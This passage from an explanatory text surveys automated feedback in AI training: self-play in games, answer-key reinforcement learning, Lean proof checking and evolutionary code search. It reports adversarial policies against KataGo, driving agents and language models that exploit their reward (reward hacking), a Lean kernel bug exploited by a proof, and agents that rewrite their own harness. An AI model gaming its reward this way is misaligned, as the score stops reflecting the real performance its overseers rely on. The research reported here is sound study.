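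They kept the reward and made the early games easier. At first the generals stood 2 to 6 steps apart. Whenever the agent won at least 60% of its test games against an opponent that moved at random, the distance grew, until it reached the 17 or more steps of the real game. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

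A common alternative is to give partial credit for progress during the game. In a separate comparison, Straka and colleagues found that after one day of training, agents with partial credit led those without it by 150 rating points, enough to win about 70% of games. After two days the lead had shrunk to 90 points, or about 63% of games, so in this game the extra feedback designed by people mainly saved time.

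Self-play has also continued to advance in games with hidden information. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego, won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, one of the game's most successful players.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

In theory, idealised self-play in a two-player zero-sum game converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how close KataGo comes to such a strategy. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and trains in much the same way as AlphaZero.

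An adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the unpatched version, it won 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes KataGo strongly superhuman. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

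Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. Yet KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped only partly, since the search relies on the same mistaken estimates. The weakness was simple enough that one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to exploit it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

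KataGo's evaluator was external to the training loop, and the results it gave were correct (an index of 1 in the terms of the previous section). But a result can correct a value estimate only for the kinds of positions that occur in training, and KataGo generated those positions by playing against a copy of itself. If neither copy rates a ring of stones as endangered, neither attacks it, and the results don't correct the mistake.

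An obvious remedy is to put the missing positions into training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already begun starting a small fraction of its self-play games from ring positions. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design that might not share the weakness. They then trained new attacks on each defended program:

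| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | A different trick, giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
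| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

With these defences, the programs learned to beat the particular attacks they had trained on, and the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. But what they learned didn't carry over to slightly different rings, although people find all these attacks about equally easy to stop.

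Because the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or against a varied population of opponents. Training against more attacks would take a lot of computation with their method, since finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them.

### When the other players are people

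Self-play in Go fell short of a theoretical guarantee, and there is no such guarantee for games that require cooperation, such as Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and an attack often succeeds only if another player's unit supports it. In the *no-press* version, players cannot talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

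Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA, a Diplomacy program, entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, it beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games. In the seven-player version, a player's score is the square of the number of centres it holds, divided by the sum of all players' squares, so equally good players average 14.3%. One copy of DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program trained on human games, scored only 11%, while one copy of SearchBot playing against six copies of DORA scored 1.1%.

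DORA played well among copies of itself but below average among other programs, probably because Diplomacy has many workable conventions. For example, two allies can attack from the left or from the right, but the attack fails if they choose differently. Two DORA programs that differed only in their random starting point were no more compatible with each other than with other programs. One copy of either among six of the other scored between 3% and 8%.

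The same research group then added human data. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a policy τ to imitate moves from human games. They then trained a new program, Diplodocus, by self-play in which each player maximises

u(π) − λD(π‖τ).

Here u(π) is the expected game score under policy π. D(π‖τ) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two policies match and grows as π favours moves that people would rarely make. A higher λ penalises departures from human play more heavily. During training, λ varies at random between players, so the simulated opponents range from close imitators to players who mostly pursue points. Diplodocus itself plays with a low λ.

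In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, each game had one program and six people. Two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA ranked 32nd of 43, with 13%. Each program played only 50 games, so the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is clear.

Both programs had an equally exact scoring rule, but the human games also supplied facts about how people play. The rules of Diplomacy don't determine which conventions people have adopted, so by the data-processing argument no amount of self-play could have revealed them.

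Driving poses a similar problem, since a car must fit in with the habits of other drivers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on the equivalent of about 60 years of driving. The reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They then placed each trained car among vehicles that followed recorded human routes. With self-play alone, the car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. When training also penalised departures from a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving, the figure fell to 0.7%.

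Despite the improvement, the share of scenarios in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The recorded vehicles also could not react to the car, so the test covers only part of what driving among people requires.

No rulebook defines good driving as exactly as the rules of chess define checkmate, so designers have to write the reward themselves. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes cars trained in simulation for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The cars learned to collect reward improperly at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Self-play may well encourage this reliance, since the other cars in training follow the same policy.

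## Reasoning: answer keys and proof checkers as feedback

Mathematics is easier to score than driving. Many problems have a single correct answer, so a program can compare each attempt with an *answer key*, a list of problems and their answers. Others ask for a proof, which a proof checker can verify step by step.

### Learning from an answer key

Language models reach more correct answers when they explain their reasoning first, but it is expensive to pay people to write thousands of explanations for a model to learn from. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the model write them instead. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs only about ten worked examples and a large set of problems with known answers. Each round has four steps:

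1. The model sees the worked examples, then writes an explanation and an answer for each problem.
2. A program compares the answers with the key and keeps the explanations that led to correct ones.
3. For each problem it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries again. If the new explanation reaches that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, as though the model had solved the problem unaided.
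4. The researchers *fine-tune* the original model on the explanations they kept, which means training it further on those examples. The new model begins the next round.

One question is where you would put grapes just before checking out, and the options include a grocery cart and a fruit market. Given the answer "grocery cart" as a hint, a model can work backwards to the explanation that groceries go in a cart before checkout.

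Filtering of this kind approximates reinforcement learning. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the change in weights that raises the expected reward fastest is

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x) ].

Here x is a problem, r is the model's explanation, ŷ is its answer and y is the answer in the key. The last factor is the change that would make this explanation and answer more likely. The factor 1(ŷ = y) is 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise, so attempts with wrong answers add nothing to the sum, just as STaR leaves them out of its training set.

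Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The tests included CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
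| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone. These scores are low by current standards, but they showed that a model could learn from its own explanations, as long as something else checked the answers.

The hints helped most when the model could solve few problems on its own. In a test on adding numbers of up to five digits, the model without hints had to become good at each length before it made progress on the next. With hints it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. On GSM8K the hints made little difference.

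Avi Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind later simplified the method in ReST-EM. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes STaR's core idea as sampling and verification, and ReST-EM adds little to that. The model writes many solutions to each problem, a program discards the wrong ones, and the researchers fine-tune on the rest. They left out STaR's hints because, in early trials, hints led to many solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. Large models trained this way did better than the same models trained on human-written solutions.

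### Reinforcement learning at scale

STaR and ReST-EM train a model only on its correct attempts, whereas reinforcement learning can also make wrong attempts less likely. Researchers call the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* when the reward comes from checking an attempt with an answer key, a program or a proof checker.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which began as an ordinary language model and never studied worked solutions written for the purpose. For each question, the model made 16 attempts. A program rewarded correct answers, and gave a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Training used group relative policy optimization, the method from the sorting example. Its full version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

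A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

A is the *advantage*, which determines how strongly training favours or discourages an attempt. Leaving the format reward aside, if 8 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If none is correct, every advantage is zero.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. Its responses also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. Training rewarded these habits only indirectly, through the correct answers they led to.

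DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning because it had found such models vulnerable to *reward hacking* in large-scale training. In reward hacking, the score rises but the performance it is supposed to measure does not improve. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power.

The researchers could also have used a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, lists why they dropped it. They found it hard to define a single step in most kinds of reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was right. Using a model to judge the steps would also invite reward hacking.

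DeepSeek needed learned reward models for R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1, because a reply's helpfulness can't be checked against an answer key. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### What an answer key misses

Checking a model's work against an answer key tests only the final answer, so it cannot distinguish good reasoning from a lucky guess. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts reason correctly and the rest guess at random. On yes-or-no questions, half the guesses are right, so only 57% of the attempts that match the key contain good reasoning. The share rises to 77% with five options, and to 99.9% on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

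Zelikman and colleagues found that a model could reach the right answer by bad reasoning on CommonsenseQA. Some explanations merely made statements related to the topic, and others asserted that the question implied the answer. Sampling more varied attempts led more of them to reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and models trained on those attempts did worse. Even so, the explanations seem to have improved overall. When 20 people ranked explanations for questions the model had answered correctly both before and after training, they were 30% more likely to prefer the later ones.

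A lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful derivation, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to express doubt. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, reports that training with this kind of reward often worsens *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

Problems that the model never solves pose a different difficulty. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a success. At 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%, and the model learns nothing from most of the computing power spent on the problem. One remedy is to give hints, as STaR did. Another is to start with easier problems, much as Straka and colleagues did by moving the generals closer together.

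### New abilities or more reliable ones

Training on an answer key makes a model more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

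A hypothetical test with two problems shows why k matters. Before training, a model solves the first problem on 5% of attempts and the second on 1%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 3% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k increased, often when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. The original models also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions.

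They conclude that current training is a form of sharpening that also loses some rarer solutions. *Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did add new ones. That makes sense, because the stronger model's solutions contain information that a "correct" or "incorrect" does not.

Lucky guesses could explain part of the result in mathematics, since they become more likely as k grows. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's explanations for the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid explanation for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The AIME sample is tiny, but the programming results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

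Other researchers reached different conclusions. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the explanation were correct, with another language model judging the explanations. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original on AIME problems even at large k. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It solved some puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. On some mathematics tests, however, they saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that choosing the order of the training problems can also take a model beyond its original abilities.

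Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts to allow. Yue and colleagues accept that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random text would contain a correct solution. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it solves the problem on 36% of attempts. The original model could already get each step right some of the time, but no realistic test would have shown it producing a full solution. Making a model more reliable at short steps can therefore give it what is, in practice, a new ability to solve long problems.

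The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured is still a drawback, because a loop cannot reward a solution that its model no longer produces. But their results describe particular training methods, and *ProRL* suggests that the narrowing depends on the task and on how the model is trained.

### How much error training can tolerate

Answer keys contain mistakes, and so do the programs that apply them. A program that compares text character by character would reject 1/e² − 1/6 if the key gives the equivalent (6 − e²)/(6e²). Rad and colleagues showed that learning can continue as long as the verdicts are better than chance, but errors still reduce accuracy somewhat.

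Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the loss from wrong verdicts on short Python problems, where unit tests serve as the answer key. Their main model scored 48.7% before training and 89.0% after training with accurate verdicts. They then reversed the verdicts on randomly chosen groups of attempts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 point of the result with accurate verdicts, and at 30% it was 2 points lower. It fell sharply when 40% or more were reversed. The margins of error allow for larger losses, up to 3 points at 20%.

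The model tolerated so much error because of how the errors were distributed. Reversing all the verdicts in a group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.3, training still pushes in the right direction on average, but with 40% of its original strength. Reversing the verdicts on individual programs within a group did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. With 10% reversed, the best score was 86.4% for individual programs and 89.1% for whole groups. Most of these comparisons rest on a few training runs.

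Plesner and colleagues also trained with a real answer key for multiple-choice science questions. The score rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with a correct key, and to 60.3% with 30% of groups reversed. They ran each version only once.

These errors are milder than those in a real answer key, because each time a question came up, a new random draw determined whether its verdicts were reversed. A misprint in a key stays there throughout training. If the model never gives the misprinted answer, all its attempts are marked wrong and it learns nothing from that question. If the misprint matches a mistake the model tends to make, every round reinforces the mistake. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with an AI judge, whose errors also follow patterns, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-weight judge but only 70.4% with a 4-billion-weight judge.

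*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account of wrong labels, suggesting that training may have seemed robust to them in earlier work only because some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. Such experiments in mathematics also call for caution because some models in the widely used Qwen family improve even when the rewards are wrong. A tolerance of 20% or 30% random errors in particular experiments therefore does not establish a safe error rate for answer keys in general.

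### How a proof checker works

Unlike an answer key, a proof checker examines the reasoning. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that every step of a *formal proof* has been checked against the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Lean, the most popular checker among mathematicians, comes with a library of nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

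Consider the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. In Lean, "n is odd" means that there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1. To prove that n² is odd, one must supply a whole number m with n² = 2m + 1. The right choice is m = 2k² + 2k, and Lean confirms that

(2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

If the proof supplied 2k² + k instead, the two sides would differ by 2k. Lean would reject the proof and report which step failed, however convincing the rest looked.

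Lean does this by treating a statement as a *type*, a precise description of what would count as a proof of it. A small program called the *kernel* checks that the proof fits the description. Proofs in this basic form are very long, and Polu, Han and Sutskever, who built an early AI prover at OpenAI, compare them to the low-level code that runs on a processor. People and AI systems usually write *tactics* instead, short commands that search for the low-level steps. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot get a wrong one accepted, because the kernel still checks the result.

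An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will mark the gap and process the rest of the file. When OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that all ten came with Lean proofs that contained no "sorry".

### Training and searching with a proof checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on the results of Lean's proof checks much as AlphaZero trained on the results of games. A language model first translated a large collection of mathematics problems into millions of formal statements in Lean, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove. Its search resembled a game in which each move is a tactic and the position is what remains to be proved. When Lean accepted a proof, training made AlphaProof more likely to use the tactics in it. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical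 Olympiad. It kept training during the competition on variations of the problems it was trying to solve.

A mistranslated problem did little harm during this training, because Lean's verdict was still correct for the statement as written. AlphaProof could therefore practise on far more problems than people could have checked by hand. (Some later systems go further and invent their own theorems.)

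A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an invalid proof, and soundness makes very long searches worthwhile. Suppose a problem is so hard that only one attempt in a million is a valid proof, and a judge wrongly accepts one invalid attempt in a thousand. After ten million attempts, the judge will have accepted about 10 valid proofs and 10,000 invalid ones, and more searching won't change that proportion. A sound checker would accept only valid proofs, so no one would need to look at the other attempts.

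Until recently, few research results could benefit from proof checkers, because people had to translate proofs into formal language by hand. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), the theorem was the last one left on a well-known list of 100 challenges for proof checkers.

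Four days later, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down under an outside force. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced some 130 billion *tokens*, or fragments of words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take one person over 700 years. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that ran the search, checked the answer. OpenAI also released a Lean version of the proof with the announcement, so mathematicians can rely on the theorem without reading the agents' messages or trusting the agents.

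Lean is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean accepted it only because of a fault in the kernel, and the developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the fault. The fault could have let Lean accept a proof of any statement, including a false one, according to the release notes for Lean (2026). A separately written checker called nanoda did not have the same fault. Running a second checker is therefore a useful precaution, although Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit different bugs in both checkers.

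### What the checker has actually proved

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts reported progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

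Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three that were withdrawn did. This is weak evidence that formal checking made a difference, because all three withdrawals came from one error, and an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without code. A better reason for confidence in formal checking is that Lean rejects any proof in which a wrong sign breaks a step.

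However, Lean code that accompanies a paper may not check the paper's main claim. Of the 290 results with code, about 38 had code that did not even state the main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved these main theorems, but a reader who saw only that it compiled could easily have assumed so.

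Even when the code does include the main theorem, the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Xena Project gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed because it cannot check it against what the author meant.

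That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier are more dangerous. In 2022, a reader noticed that one of the formal problems in an OpenAI announcement had an f where it should have had a g. In the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022), Polu agreed that the typo had made the problem much easier. Because the proof was still valid for the statement as written, as Polu pointed out, a training loop would have rewarded it in full.

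An expert can usually spot such errors in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In late 2026, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, relied on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Understanding the theorem's formal statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

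The risk is greater when the same system writes both the statement and the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's prover takes a problem from researchers in ordinary language and translates it into Lean before proving it. Lean's check of the proof is external feedback, but the translation comes from the model, much as the expected answers do when a model writes its own tests, so someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

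Even a correct statement may cover only part of what a paper claims. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They claim to disprove it with a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which does not follow from the theorem Lean checked.

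## Code: tests and benchmarks as feedback

Most software has no formal specification for a proof checker to work from, so programmers find out whether it works by running it. A computer can run and score thousands of programs without human help. Besides recording a pass or a fail, the score can measure how fast a program is or how good a solution it finds.

### Evolutionary code search

In evolutionary code search, a language model edits an existing program and an evaluator runs and scores the result. A database keeps programs that are good or unusual, and later edits start from these. In pseudocode:

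```
database = starting program and its score
repeat until the computing budget runs out:
    parent, examples = pick programs from database
    edit  = language_model(task, parent, examples, scores)
    child = parent with edit applied
    score = evaluate(child)
    add child and score to database
return the best program
```

Scoring every edit makes large changes feasible. Suppose the best program differs from the starting one by 15 changes, each of which raises the score, and the model finds the next change once in 100 attempts. A search that keeps each change as it appears needs about 1,500 attempts, whereas the chance of making all 15 in a single attempt is 1 in 10³⁰.

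This calculation assumes that every change helps on its own. In practice, a useful change may lower the score until a later one complements it, so the database also keeps a variety of programs. One common method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into categories, such as short and long, and keeps the best in each. Another divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole population.

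Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that the method could produce new mathematics. Their system, FunSearch, worked on cap sets, which are collections of points with no three on a line, in a grid with three values in each dimension. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a function that builds one with 512. It also found packing rules that fit items into fewer boxes than standard rules did.

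FunSearch could evolve only one short Python function at a time, typically of 10 to 20 lines, and needed millions of samples from its language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of code in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the difference to stronger language models and to prompts that include earlier programs, their scores and background on the problem. Testing a single program can take 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve starts with quick tests and moves on to harder ones only if the program does well.

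### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Mathematicians already knew some methods that take fewer than 49, but those can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, as Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's can.

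The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds with each level of recursion. For matrices with about a million rows, the method applies at ten levels, and (48/49)¹⁰ is 0.81, so it needs 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

AlphaEvolve found the new method by evolving a program that searches for such methods, rather than writing the method directly. It started from a standard search algorithm and improved it through 15 successive edits. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded the numbers in each answer to the nearest whole or half number, so that an approximate method could not pass as exact.

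Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. One problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593, one more than the previous record.

Novikov and colleagues disabled some parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. The search did worse on matrix multiplication when it used only a small language model, when the prompts lacked background on the problem, when the model could edit only one part of the program, and when it could not help write its own prompts. It also did worse when every edit started from the original program instead of from a program in the database.

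In that last version, the evaluator still picked the best of many independent attempts. That version's weaker results therefore suggest that scores help both to choose the final program and to give the model better programs to start from. Each of these comparisons averages three runs.

### Savings in Google's own computing

Google's data centres run a huge number of jobs, and a scheduler has to assign each one to a machine. If a machine runs out of processor capacity while it still has plenty of memory, nobody can use the memory. AlphaEvolve found a formula that ranks the available machines:

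score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, other things being equal. If a job would use half of each on one machine, the score is −3. If it would use half the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory on another, the score is −5.8. The last two terms penalise the second machine because the job would leave it with a lot of free memory but comparatively little free processor capacity.

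The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and deployed it across its data centres only after it had beaten the existing rule. Google measured the effect after deployment and found that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing resources. Even a gap in the simulator would have done limited harm, because the formula only ranks machines that can already run the job.

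AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. Training a model involves multiplying large matrices, which a program must divide into blocks that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules for choosing the blocks, and the evaluator measured running times on real chips. Half of the matrix shapes were used in the search, and the rest were kept for testing. The new rules made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days, while engineers usually need months.

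This is a case of an AI system improving the process that produces it, but the gain was limited. The figures imply that the operation had taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. A shorter training run also produces a better model only if someone uses the time saved for further training or research.

In another project, AlphaEvolve sped up a version of FlashAttention, a core operation of language models, by 32%. During the search, the evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs. This comparison could miss a rare error, but human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input.

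### Who writes the scoring function

People decided what counted as better in all of these projects. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides AlphaEvolve's evaluator. In Google's projects, the engineers chose goals such as a shorter running time. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested many of the open problems and advised on how to formulate them so that a program could score solutions.

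That can be the hardest part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Many requirements became clear only after they saw the first results, partly because a thorough search exposes flaws in its evaluator. Newer applications divide the work in the same way. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns computing on encrypted data, a programmer supplies the instructions, the first program and the evaluator.

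AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity. But it can't work on problems where someone has to run each experiment by hand, which rules out much of laboratory science.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve improves other programs but not its own search procedure. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, was an early attempt at a system that also improves its own search procedure. Eric Zelikman, who also led the work on STaR, introduced it with colleagues in 2023.

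STOP starts with a short program called an improver. Given any program s and a function u that scores programs, the improver asks a language model for better versions of s and returns the one that u scores highest. The quality of an improver I is the average score of the programs it produces:

U(I) = average of u( I(u, s) ) over a set of tasks.

The improver I is itself a program that U can score, so it can work on its own code, and the next version is I(U, I). With GPT-4 as the language model, later improvers did better on new tasks, and some used well-known search methods such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, performance mostly declined. The scoring functions were the same in both cases, so improvement required a model that could propose changes worth selecting as well as a good evaluator.

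The Darwin Gödel Machine lets a coding agent modify its own harness, including its prompts, tools and workflow. Zhang and colleagues began with one agent that had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. They then ran 80 rounds of modification, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects.

Each round starts by choosing a parent from an *archive* of earlier agents. Agents are more likely to be chosen if they have higher scores or fewer working offspring. In a simplified version, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. Suppose the archive holds agent A, which scores 20%, and agents B and C, which each score 40%. C has three offspring and the others have none. The weights of A, B and C are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, which give them a 29%, 57% and 14% chance of becoming the parent.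 C is half as likely to be chosen as A, despite its higher score, because it already has three offspring.

The parent agent examines the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes the code for it, which produces a new agent. The new agent first tries 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it tries 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two tries another 140.

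The archive keeps every agent that still runs and can edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. The agents gained tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing short pieces of text. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose among them.

### Gains that carried over

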